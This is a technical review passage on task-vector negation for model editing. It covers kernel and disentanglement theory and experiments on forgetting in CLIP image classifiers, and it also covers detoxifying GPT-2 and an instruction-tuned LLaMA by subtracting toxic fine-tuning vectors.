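The linearized model also helps explain how an edit to most of the weights can leave an output unchanged. In the earlier two-weight network, the weights are (2.0, 1.0) and the task vector is (0.6, −0.2). Suppose the output is 2w₁ − w₂ for a target input and w₁ + 3w₂ for a control input. Subtracting the whole task vector changes the weights to (1.4, 1.2). The target output drops from 3.0 to 1.6, while the control output stays at 5.0. The control output depends on both weights, but the effects of the two changes cancel because its gradient, (1, 3), is orthogonal to the task vector.

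High dimensionality alone doesn't explain why, in a real network, the task vector τ should be close to orthogonal to the gradients of so many unrelated inputs. A random vector in a space with millions of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to almost any other vector, but τ isn't random. Fine-tuning builds it out of gradients, which are the directions in which the network's outputs are sensitive.

Consider a single logit. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by a sum of the training inputs' gradients, each multiplied by a number that depends on how wrong the model is on that input. In a linearized model these gradients never change, so every later step adds more of the same ones. By the end of training,

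τ = Σ βᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ0)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the βᵢ are the accumulated multipliers. Taking the dot product of both sides with the gradient at a new input x gives

s(x) = Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ0) · ∇f(x; θ0)

The function k, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. With several classes, each kernel value becomes a matrix, because training on one class can change the logits of the others. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, so the formula would be only approximate even if CLIP were linear.

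The next table gives invented kernel values for two traffic signs and two cars.

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the logit is for "stop sign", sign 1 is a stop sign and sign 2 isn't, and fine-tuning on the two signs ends with multipliers of 1 and −1. Then s is 2 − 1 = 1 on sign 1 and 1 − 2 = −1 on sign 2. s is zero on both cars, so subtraction has no effect on them.

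Subtraction could also leave the cars' logits nearly unchanged if their kernel values were large, as long as the contributions from the two signs canceled. If car 1 had a kernel value of 1 with each sign, its s would be 1 − 1 = 0. But if it had a value of 1 with sign 1 and 0 with sign 2, its s would be 1, and subtraction would change its logit as much as the stop sign's. Collateral damage is therefore small when the control inputs have small kernel values with the training inputs or when the contributions cancel in the sum.

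In this model, every control logit drifts in proportion to α, but accuracy need not fall in proportion. At first, the drift is large enough to change only the closest decisions. As α grows, the drift exceeds larger and larger leads. This would explain why, in the long sweep with the last-layer edit, ImageNet accuracy fell slowly at first and then much faster. Target accuracy falls early because fine-tuning changed the target's leads much more than the control's.

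A different explanation for the small damage is simply that task vectors are short. Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on this basis without assuming that the network is linear. Let C be an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, H the curvature of the control task's loss, and ε an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the vectors of different tasks. For α up to 1, subtracting one task's vector raises the control task's loss by at most

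HC(3/2 + ε)

If the task vectors are short and the loss is not sharply curved, the collateral damage must be small. Zeng and colleagues conclude that negation will not harm unrelated tasks.

However, the bound can't explain selectivity. Even with orthogonal vectors, where ε is zero, the limit is still 1.5HC. The same argument also limits the damage to the target. At α = 1, with orthogonal vectors and equal curvature, the control loss is at most HC above the level that fine-tuning on the control would reach, and the target loss is at most 2HC above the level that fine-tuning on the target reached. This factor of two is far too small to explain the selectivity of negation on CLIP. The bound also barely depends on the vector's direction, so a random vector of the same length would satisfy it equally well.

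### Localized eigenfunctions

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* looks for the source of the separation in the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction is a pattern of values over the inputs that the kernel only multiplies by a constant. For example, if the four images in the table above are given the values (1, 1, 0, 0), multiplying each row by these values entry by entry and summing gives (3, 3, 0, 0), which is 3 times the original pattern. The other three eigenfunctions are (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1).

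Any function that fine-tuning can add to a linearized model is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. In the example, two of them are zero on the cars and two are zero on the signs, so each is localized on one kind of image. A traffic sign task needs only the pair that is zero on cars, so its s is also zero on cars. More generally, the paper proves that if every task can be represented with eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own set of inputs, the linearized model has the task arithmetic property.

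To test whether CLIP has such eigenfunctions, the paper computed kernel values for ViT-B/32 on 200 random training images from each dataset. In the main example, the task was RESISC45 (aerial photographs) and the control was Cars. For each image, the paper summed the squared values of the eigenfunctions, which it calls the local energy. If the eigenfunctions are localized, this energy should be concentrated on the aerial photographs. The energy was significantly higher on the aerial photographs than on the cars for every output class, and other pairs of datasets gave similar results.

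This evidence supports the kernel account, but it is fairly coarse. The energy on the control images was lower but not zero. The sum also counts every eigenfunction equally, including any that the fine-tuned model hardly uses, so it doesn't measure s(x) or predict how many control images an edit would make the model misclassify. Aerial photographs and cars also look very different, so they are easy to separate.

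Localization is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose there is one target image and one control image, and the eigenfunctions' values on them are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither eigenfunction is localized, since both are nonzero on the control image. But a task that uses the two in equal amounts doesn't change the output on the control image, because their sum is (2, 0). The paper shows that localization becomes necessary when the nonzero eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs, meaning that no weighted sum of them cancels on all of a task's inputs.

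For example, when inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of an untrained, fully connected network are sine and cosine waves. These waves extend around the whole circle, and no combination of them cancels out along an entire arc. If two tasks occupy different arcs, editing one will always disturb the other.

Experiments with untrained image models support this. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* replaced CLIP's pre-trained weights with random ones, fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on each of the eight tasks and added all eight vectors together. The separate models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the combined model averaged only 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% of the network before any training. When the paper linearized the network first, the average also fell, from 27.8% for the separate models to 3.8% for the combined one. The effects of the vectors add up exactly in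 a linearized model, so curvature can't explain this drop, and the tasks must be interfering with one another through the kernel. Pre-training evidently separates them.

### Do separate features cause it?

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* argues that disentanglement describes the desired outcome but not its cause. The paper proposes that the cause is task-feature specialization, where the pre-trained network uses different internal features for different tasks. For example, recognizing cars and recognizing handwritten digits might depend on non-overlapping sets of features in the same layer.

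The argument begins from a condition that should look familiar. In a linearized model, disentanglement holds if the task vector is orthogonal to the output gradient at every input of every other task. In the notation used here, this is just s(x) = 0 on those inputs. The paper then divides a layer's weight matrix into columns and treats each column as the weights of one feature. The layer's contribution to s(x) is a sum with one term per feature:

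(change in the feature's weights) · (sensitivity of the output to those weights at x)

Suppose the vector comes from fine-tuning on cars and x is a handwritten digit. If a feature matters for cars, by assumption it doesn't matter for digits, so the sensitivity is zero. If a feature doesn't matter for cars, changing it wouldn't help fine-tuning on cars, so the change is zero. Every term therefore has a factor of zero, and the sum is zero.

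Unlike the definition of disentanglement, the proof gives a mechanism, but it depends on linearity in two ways. Linearity allows the change in output to be written as a dot product, and it guarantees that a feature irrelevant to cars at the start of fine-tuning remains irrelevant throughout. CLIP's fine-tuning fails the test for linearity, so the theorem applies only as an approximation to the networks it is meant to explain.

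The assumption of disjoint features is a bigger difficulty. According to the paper, specialization "rarely holds" in practice because different tasks often rely on the same features. Edges and textures, for example, are useful for recognizing almost anything. When tasks share a feature, both factors in its term are usually nonzero and the guarantee no longer applies. Partial specialization, cancellation between terms, or both would have to protect real networks, but the theorem doesn't determine how much each contributes. The finding that 5–10% of a combined task vector's entries are enough for forgetting shows that the useful part of one vector can be small, but it doesn't show that different tasks use different parts.

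The paper looks to the geometry of the weights for evidence that something like specialization exists. With some further assumptions about how layers normalize their inputs, specialization implies that the weight columns of features for different tasks are orthogonal. In a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between pairs of columns are sharply concentrated around 90°. The paper treats this as a diagnostic clue and not as a cause of disentanglement, but even that may overstate its value as evidence. ViT-B/16 has a width of 768, and two random vectors with 768 entries typically form an angle within about 2° of a right angle, so we would expect a peak at 90° even in a layer with no specialized features. Supporting the theory would require showing that columns are closer to orthogonal than chance, or more orthogonal between tasks than within them.

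Where features overlap, the paper suggests creating the task vector with a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal. How well this penalty works is a separate question from whether specialization explains ordinary negation.

### Similar tasks are harder to separate

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid linearization by studying a much smaller network, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models and the CLIP models discussed here. Each task is a yes-or-no question about whether an input contains more copies of a certain pattern or of its opposite, and the correlation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns. Li and colleagues add the vector of a task to be kept and subtract α times the vector of a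 task to be forgotten. If the patterns are orthogonal, the model does well on the first task and badly on the second for any α from zero up to some limit. If the tasks contradict each other, subtraction also works, but over a range of α that narrows as the contradiction gets stronger. If the tasks are aligned, the paper's guarantee doesn't cover subtraction; it covers only tasks that are not too similar, and only coefficients that leave the second vector out or add a little of it.

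Of these results, only the theorem proves large errors on the target and small errors on another task in a nonlinear network. However, its criterion for forgetting is easy to meet. The analysis starts from random weights, so the model has never learned the target, and leaving out the target's vector already counts as success. In practice, people use negation on abilities that the pre-trained model has.

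Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with a pre-trained image model. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, and the digits were colored red or green. In aligned tasks, color was linked to the answer in the same way, and in contradictory tasks, it was linked in opposite ways. In irrelevant tasks, color was uninformative in the task to be forgotten. The table shows accuracy in percent at the α that gave the largest gap between the tasks.

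| Relation between tasks | Best α | Task to keep | Task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |

When the tasks are irrelevant to each other, subtraction leaves the model guessing on the target task and costs it almost no accuracy on the other. When the tasks are aligned, the best choice is not to subtract at all, so the model keeps the ability it was supposed to lose. Even the "irrelevant" tasks both ask for the parity of a digit and differ only in the role of color. Selective forgetting was therefore possible between tasks that share their images and their question, provided that the model had learned to answer them in different ways.

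### When the target has no inputs of its own

The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is often reasonable for image classifiers, because a picture usually shows which task it belongs to. A handwritten digit, for example, is easy to tell from a satellite photograph. But a photograph of a minivan is a valid input for both Cars and ImageNet. Subtracting either task's vector should change the model's output on that photograph for one task and preserve it for the other, and the edited model can't do both.

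The assumption fails completely when the target is a manner of responding. A language model can continue the same prompt with an insult or with something civil, so no set of prompts belongs only to abusive text. Defining the target's inputs as all prompts that might lead to abuse would include nearly every prompt, and so would place no limits on the edit. A subtraction that made the model reply to everything with gibberish would count as perfectly disentangled, because there would be no inputs outside the target on which to find damage.

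Sign reversal still makes sense in this setting. Suppose the prompt is "My neighbor is a" and the model gives logits of 2.0 to "moron", 1.8 to "teacher" and 1.5 to "nurse". If fine-tuning on abusive comments adds (2, 0, 0) to these logits, subtracting half of that change leaves (1.0, 1.8, 1.5), which makes "teacher" the most likely next word. The edit is selective between outputs for the same input, not between different inputs.

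For this to happen in general, training the model to write one insult must raise the logits of other insults without changing the choice between "teacher" and "nurse". The kernel can express this condition because, for a model with several outputs, it describes how training on one output affects each of the others. But the measurements on RESISC45 and Cars concern separation between kinds of images, so they are not evidence that a language model separates kinds of replies to the same prompt.

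We might also expect more overlap because abusive comments share many traits besides abuse, such as short sentences, informal spelling and a few common topics. Fine-tuning teaches the model these traits along with the abuse, so s(x) includes them all and subtraction reverses them together.

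## Experiments that test the theory by changing how the vector is made

For image classifiers, the 95% rule limits how much of a task vector one can subtract by capping the loss of ImageNet accuracy. The theory therefore predicts that a vector that disturbs other inputs less will allow a larger subtraction, so the model will forget more for the same loss of accuracy. Researchers have tried to make vectors more local in this sense by linearizing the model, adding penalties to fine-tuning and combining many fine-tuning runs.

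### Linearizing the model

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* provides the main test, which compares three methods on the eight tasks and three CLIP models of the original benchmark. Ordinary negation subtracts an ordinary task vector from CLIP. Post-hoc linearization subtracts the same vector from the linearized model, the first-order approximation of CLIP around its pre-trained weights. Linearized fine-tuning trains the linearized model itself, which produces a different vector, and subtracts that vector from the linearized model. α was chosen separately for each method. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

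| Model and task | Pre-trained | Ordinary negation | Post-hoc linearization | Linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target | 48.4 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.4 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| ViT-B/16, target | 55.2 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/14, target | 64.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 72.5 |

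Both linearized methods produce much more forgetting than ordinary negation at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Post-hoc linearization is the more informative comparison because it keeps the same vector and changes only the function from weights to outputs. That change accounts for 9.2 of the 13.1 points that linearized fine-tuning gains over ordinary negation on ViT-B/32, and 5.9 of the 10.1 points on ViT-L/14. On ViT-B/16 it accounts for the whole gain, and training a vector specifically for the linearized model does not help.

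The linearized model forgets better than the real network, which is puzzling because CLIP does not fine-tune linearly and the linearized model approximates it poorly. In the paper, the real ViT-B/32 averaged 71.4% on the tasks after all eight ordinary task vectors were added, while the linearized one averaged only 57.1%.

One possible explanation is that curvature strengthens the effect of adding a vector and weakens the effect of subtracting it. Moving a real network's weights by τ changes its output by the sum of a linear part and a curved part. The linear part changes sign when τ does, but the curved part mostly doesn't, just as −3 and 3 have the same square. Suppose fine-tuning increases the correct class's lead by 3, with 2 coming from the linear part and 1 from the curved part. The linearized model lacks the curved part, so its lead grows by only 2 and it is a worse classifier. But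 subtracting the whole vector lowers the lead by 2 in the linearized model and by only 1 in the real network, where the curved part still adds 1.

The paper attributes the improvement to greater weight disentanglement. Both explanations may be right, and these accuracies can't distinguish them, because linearizing a model makes the reversal exact and may also make the vector's effects more local.

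The results are evidence against the idea that ordinary negation works because CLIP is linear. If only the linear part of the network mattered, ordinary negation and post-hoc linearization would make the model forget the task equally well, but they don't. The gap is smaller on ViT-L/14, which is consistent with the paper's finding that larger models stay closer to their linear approximation.

Linearization also makes the model slower to run and to fine-tune. The edited model has to stay in its linearized form, which takes two or three times as long per image. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on Cars took 281 minutes with linearization and 158 without, and linearization raised peak memory from about 43 to 68 gigabytes.

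### Maps of the disentanglement error

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested whether linearized models are more local by mapping the disentanglement error, which counts the predictions that one task's vector changes on another task's images. Each map covers two tasks, with the coefficients of their vectors on the axes and color showing the error at each of 400 combinations. Negating a single task means moving from the center of the map in the negative direction along one axis.

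For ViT-B/32, the region of low error around the center is considerably larger in the linearized model than in CLIP itself, both for ordinary vectors and for vectors from linearized fine-tuning. The region also grows with model size on DTD and SUN397, the pair the paper compared, which is consistent with larger models forgetting better. The paper suggests that each weight in a larger model has to change less to fit the training images, so the model stays closer to linear.

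So the models with larger low-error regions also forget more. This supports the locality explanation, although the maps show interference between pairs of the eight target tasks, while the negation results depend on how much accuracy the model loses on ImageNet.

The maps also help explain the random-initialization experiment, in which adding eight task vectors to an untrained ViT-B/32 left its accuracy near chance. The larger models failed in the same way. Untrained copies of ViT-B/16 averaged 40.6% accuracy when fine-tuned separately, but adding their task vectors together gave 4.5%. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 18.0% and 4.8%.

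These accuracies cover only addition. The experiment can't meaningfully be repeated for negation, because an untrained network scores about 5% on the tasks and so has no ability to remove. Adding eight vectors at once is also a harder test than subtracting one, so a network might fail it and still work well after a single subtraction. The maps are closer to negation because they involve only two vectors and include negative coefficients. For an untrained ViT-B/32, they show high error for every pair of tasks, which is better evidence than the accuracies that the separation comes from pre-training.

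### Penalizing changes on other inputs

The most direct way to test locality is to train a vector to leave other inputs alone. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, do this with the linearized model. In such a model, adding the vector τ changes the output for an input x by s(x), the quantity that should be zero outside the target task. They add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that is proportional to the average squared size of s(x) over the inputs of other tasks. This average equals

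τᵀGτ

where G is a matrix built from the pre-trained model's gradients on those inputs. Once someone has computed G, the person training the vector no longer needs the other tasks' images. However, G has a row and a column for every weight, which for ViT-L/14 means roughly 10¹⁷ entries. Porrello and colleagues therefore approximate it with two small matrices per layer.

The next table gives their results under the 95% rule. It includes τJp, an earlier penalty by Yoshida and colleagues that also limits changes on other inputs but needs the actual images.

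| Model and task | Ordinary | Linearized | Linearized with τJp | Linearized with the G penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target | 20.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT-B/16, target | 20.4 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 65.3 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| ViT-L/14, target | 18.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 72.4 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 72.6 |

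With the G penalty, all three models lose more target accuracy and keep more ImageNet accuracy than with linearized fine-tuning alone. Their target accuracy falls below the roughly 5% that an untrained network gets, so the subtraction must be moving their predictions away from the right answers.

This is the best evidence for the role of locality, because Porrello and colleagues also measured locality. With their penalty, the squared size of s(x) was close to zero on images from other tasks and much larger on the vector's own task. Without the penalty, the two were much less clearly separated. Both versions are linearized, so exact sign reversal can't explain the difference.

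Porrello and colleagues appear to have included ImageNet in the penalty, which weakens the test because they trained the vectors to protect the same dataset that they used as the control. Low damage on ImageNet therefore shows that the penalty works on inputs it covers, but is little evidence that it works on others. A separate experiment on addition indicates that protecting ImageNet also protects quite different images. When they computed G from ImageNet alone and added all eight vectors to ViT-B/32, the model averaged 84.7% on the tasks, compared with 86.0% using statistics from the tasks themselves and 78.8% without a penalty.

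They also used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times that of the original benchmark, and dropped the usual limit on gradient size. With these settings but no penalty, ViT-B/32 averaged 75.2% on addition, slightly worse than the 76.7% from the older settings, so the penalty probably explains the improvement. They made this comparison only for addition, though, and a higher learning rate could matter more for negation if it produces longer vectors.

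### Making the update orthogonal

OrthoReg, the penalty proposed in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, constrains the vector without using other tasks at all. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's weight matrix. The penalty for the layer is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars mean summing the squares of all entries. The entries of ΔWᵀΔW are the dot products between columns of the update, so the penalty is zero when every column has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Two columns of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) incur no penalty. Two identical columns of (0.6, 0.8) incur a penalty of 2, and so does an update of all zeros.

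The penalty therefore controls the update's length as well as its angles. The paper emphasizes that the penalty keeps vectors from growing too long, but it also pushes columns shorter than 1 to grow.

The paper tested OrthoReg with four kinds of fine-tuning. One trains only the attention layers, which *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) recommends because it keeps weight disentanglement strong over a wider range of α. Another trains low-rank updates to those layers. The table shows target accuracy in percent after negation, without and with the penalty.

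| Fine-tuning | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.05 → 18.55 | 20.29 → 19.51 | 18.09 → 16.33 |
| Linearized | 11.47 → 11.39 | 9.33 → 7.49 | 8.36 → 8.36 |
| Attention only | 19.39 → 15.67 | 19.20 → 14.78 | 24.85 → 14.67 |
| Low-rank attention | 20.10 → 19.19 | 19.44 → 17.25 | 22.17 → 13.94 |

The largest gain is 10.18 points, for attention-only fine-tuning on ViT-L/14. In this case, OrthoReg also doubled the loss in ImageNet accuracy, which fell from 77.44% to 75.40% with OrthoReg and to 76.42% without it. The paper nevertheless describes this as forgetting more without compromising ImageNet.

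The model without OrthoReg could have forgotten more under the rule, which allowed ImageNet accuracy to drop to about 73.6%. When the paper relaxed the rule from 95% to 90% and then 80%, this model's results stayed at 24.85% and 76.42%, apparently because the search had already reached α = 1, the largest value tested. A longer vector or a wider range of α would have allowed a larger subtraction. Some or all of the 10.18 points may therefore come from the vector's length instead of its direction.

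The same limit probably explains why attention-only fine-tuning seems to forget less than ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-L/14, even though its vectors are supposed to be more local. Without the penalty, attention-only fine-tuning ends with target accuracy 6.76 points higher, but also ImageNet accuracy 2.03 points higher. A fair comparison would require trying values of α above 1.

The evidence for OrthoReg is clearer with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty lowered target accuracy on all three models, by 6.50, 0.78 and 1.76 points, while ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.16, 1.04 and 1.00 points. Because both measures improved, a larger subtraction in the same direction is unlikely to explain the result. However, the improvement is large only on ViT-B/32.

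It is less certain why OrthoReg helps. The paper found that it makes the vectors of different tasks more orthogonal, and argues that this reduces interference. Its proof assumes that the updates for two tasks are independent random matrices with orthogonal columns. Random matrices without orthogonal columns would also have an expected dot product of zero, so the proof's result follows mostly from the assumed randomness. The measured angles between the vectors are better evidence. The paper also argues that linearized fine-tuning already makes the vectors nearly orthogonal, which would explain why OrthoReg adds so little to it.

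### Combining many fine-tuning runs

These comparisons all depend on how well each method is tuned, because fine-tuning settings alone can change forgetting about as much as linearization does. Kim and colleagues searched for good settings for both kinds of fine-tuning, and linearization still did better. On ViT-B/32, subtracting their best single vector reduced target accuracy to 8.88% with linearized fine-tuning and 23.63% with ordinary fine-tuning. On ViT-B/16, the figures were 6.92% and 20.64%.

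NegMerge, a method of combining runs, is based on the conjecture that vector entries with the same sign in every run reflect the target task, while entries with conflicting signs mostly reflect the settings of each run. If so, removing the conflicting entries should reduce collateral damage without reducing forgetting much.

Adding the vectors to ViT-B/32 instead of subtracting them tests the theory directly. The table shows accuracy in percent on each vector's own task and on ImageNet, where accuracy is 66.7% before any vector is added.

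| Task | Pre-trained: task | Best single vector: task | ImageNet | NegMerge: task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 59.6 | 86.6 | 52.7 | 87.1 | 61.7 |
| DTD | 43.9 | 76.9 | 48.4 | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| SUN397 | 63.3 | 76.5 | 55.7 | 76.3 | 63.4 |

Adding the filtered vectors teaches the model the tasks about as well, and ImageNet accuracy falls by only 3.3 to 5.0 points instead of 11.0 to 18.3. But the benefit for negation is modest. At similar ImageNet accuracy, NegMerge lowers average target accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points more than the best single vector, depending on the model. With linearized fine-tuning, the gains shrink to 0.9 and 0.3 points on the two smaller models. How little damage a vector does when added is evidently a poor guide to how well subtracting it will work.

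The figure of 5–10% nonzero entries also exaggerates the sign filter's effect on these vectors, because the zeros include weights that stayed frozen during fine-tuning. The other merging methods that Kim and colleagues tested change only 50–60% of the weights, so the filter removes most of the changes but not nine-tenths of them.

More filtering doesn't always help. Accuracy on Cars after negation fell from 30.5% with 5 runs to 26.6% with 10, but was 27.4% with 30.

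### Other models and other controls

Each of these experiments changes something besides locality. Linearization makes sign reversal exact, OrthoReg affects the vector's length, and NegMerge averages out differences between runs. Nearly all of these changes improve forgetting, which is encouraging given how different they are, and a common cause is plausible. But the experiments use the same family of models, the same eight tasks and usually the same control, so they could all fail to detect the same problems.

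Relying on ImageNet is a particular concern because a vector that forgets more at the same ImageNet accuracy could be damaging performance on other tasks. Results may not carry over even between close relatives of CLIP. With the last-layer edit from *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, OpenCLIP kept more of its CIFAR-100 accuracy than its relatives did at every edit strength, regardless of which model family supplied the record.

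Kim and colleagues tested negation on conventional classifiers. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18, an image model, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget a random tenth of its training images. Here they could retrain a model without those images and use it as the standard for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Images to forget | Images to keep | New images |
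|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Best single vector | 94.9 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| NegMerge | 96.6 | 99.2 | 92.7 |

The single vector matches the retrained model almost exactly on the images to forget but loses more accuracy on the others. NegMerge forgets less but preserves more accuracy on the other images. This comparison provides little evidence about whether negation can remove a whole ability, because even the retrained model recognizes most of the forgotten images, having learned the same ten classes from the rest of the data.

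Evidence about disentanglement outside image models is even more limited. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* mapped the disentanglement error for T5-Base, a language model, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering science questions. As with image models, it found a region of low error around the pre-trained weights. But the two tasks have clearly different inputs, which makes them easier to separate than abusive and civil replies to the same prompt.

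## Language models: toxic text and memorized documents

Subtracting a task vector has made several language models much less toxic with modest side effects, but it removed almost nothing in the best-known benchmark for memorized text. These results are mostly the opposite of what the theory of weight disentanglement seems to suggest. Toxic text looks harder to remove because no set of prompts is specific to it, whereas a memorized passage can be identified by its opening words.

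### Making GPT-2 less toxic

The first test, in 2022, used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models and only continues the text it receives. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes through the most toxic posts in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, and subtracted the task vector. They had each model continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and used the classifier Detoxify to count the toxic continuations. They chose the phrase to provoke toxic text, so the percentages don't measure how often the models produce it in ordinary use.

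| GPT-2 Large | Toxic generations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on civil comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |

Subtracting the task vector eliminated five-sixths of the toxic continuations and raised perplexity by 0.5, the largest increase the selection rule allowed. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither number. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text completely, but only by destroying the model's ability to write. Its perplexity rose above ten billion, while guessing uniformly at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000.

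Fine-tuning on civil comments, those with a toxicity score below 0.2, is a more serious alternative to subtraction. It left more than twice as many toxic continuations and raised perplexity by 0.8. Subtraction was limited to an increase of 0.5, so the same limit evidently didn't apply to both methods. Moving the fine-tuned model partway back toward the original weights might have lowered its perplexity, but it would probably also have increased toxic text.

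The effect is weaker in smaller models. Toxic generations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where a random vector alone gave 3.2%. The drop in GPT-2 Small is from 37 to 25 toxic continuations in 1,000, which could plausibly be chance. The limit on perplexity may not explain the weaker effect in GPT-2 Small, because the model's perplexity rose by only 0.1. The limit of half a point was a little stricter for this model, though, at 2% of its perplexity compared with 3% of GPT-2 Large's.

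Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a narrow control because it measures how well a model predicts encyclopedia articles, which contain little slang and almost no conversation. The model fine-tuned on toxic comments writes toxic text more than half the time, yet its perplexity is only 0.2 higher than the original model's. Perplexity could therefore also stay nearly the same after an edit that made the model worse at casual conversation, or at discussing abuse without being abusive.

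Ilharco and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for measuring toxicity. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the most toxic one. This is a stricter test because even a model that is rarely toxic can fail once in 25 attempts. Subtraction reduced this worst-case toxicity too, with little change in GPT-2 Large's perplexity, but they still saw a lot of room for improvement on the 1,200 most challenging prompts.

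### Subtracting an adapter from an instruction-tuned model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, applied negation to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays frozen. A low-rank adapter is the product BA of two thin matrices. Flipping the sign of every weight in it would change nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so they flipped only B. When they flipped both as a check, the model remained exactly as toxic as the adapter had made it.

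They first repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment with the same prompt and the same limit on perplexity. In their runs, 5.8% of the original model's text was toxic. Subtracting the full task vector lowered this to 2.0%, and subtracting a low-rank adapter lowered it to 0.1%. Subtracting the adapter also raised perplexity less, by 0.23 instead of 0.50.

This result doesn't fit the loose link between fine-tuning gain and forgetting seen in image classifiers. Full fine-tuning made the model more toxic than the adapter did (50.2% against 34.3%), but subtracting its vector removed less toxicity. This is probably because the limit on perplexity allowed α = 1 for the adapter but only 0.5 for the full vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change far fewer weights.

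Their second experiment used Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA with a low-rank adapter trained to follow instructions. To build a toxic counterpart, they used ChatGPT to write an instruction that each toxic comment might be answering. This gave 26,792 pairs of instructions and toxic replies.

Such data teach two things at once, how to answer instructions and how to be toxic. Suppose that fine-tuning the base model θ0 on them adds i + t to the weights, where i is the change that produces instruction-following and t is the change that produces toxicity. If Alpaca-LoRA has weights θ0 + i, subtracting the whole vector gives

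θ0 + i − α(i + t) = θ0 + (1 − α)i − αt

At α = 0.4, the edit would undo 40% of the instruction training along with reversing the toxicity.

Zhang and colleagues started the toxic training from Alpaca-LoRA instead. That model already follows instructions, so the toxic training should add mostly t, and subtracting this change gives roughly θ0 + i − αt. They don't state this reason, but it is the natural one for the design. The separation is unlikely to be perfect, because the toxic replies also share an informal style.

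They tested the edit at α = 0.4 on 100 toxic and 100 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Toxic instructions: before | After | Ordinary instructions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 20% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average toxicity score | 0.321 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Helpfulness | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.87 | 7.63 |

The edited model appears to still follow instructions. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred its replies to toxic instructions 36% of the time and the original model's 24% of the time. For ordinary instructions, they preferred the edited model's replies 27% of the time and the original's 31%, a difference too small to show a real loss with 100 examples. However, the raters were the paper's authors, and their agreement rate was 78% on a sample of 50 pairs.

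The instructions labeled toxic also include some fairly mild ones, because the cutoff was a toxicity score of only 0.01. One asks whether it is pathetic to be unable to handle multiple accounts. Another tells the model to insult someone on the internet. The original model produced an insult, while the edited model declined. The refusal surprised Zhang and colleagues because their fine-tuning data contained no similar refusals. It could happen if subtraction mainly makes insulting replies less likely, leaving a refusal as the most likely answer.

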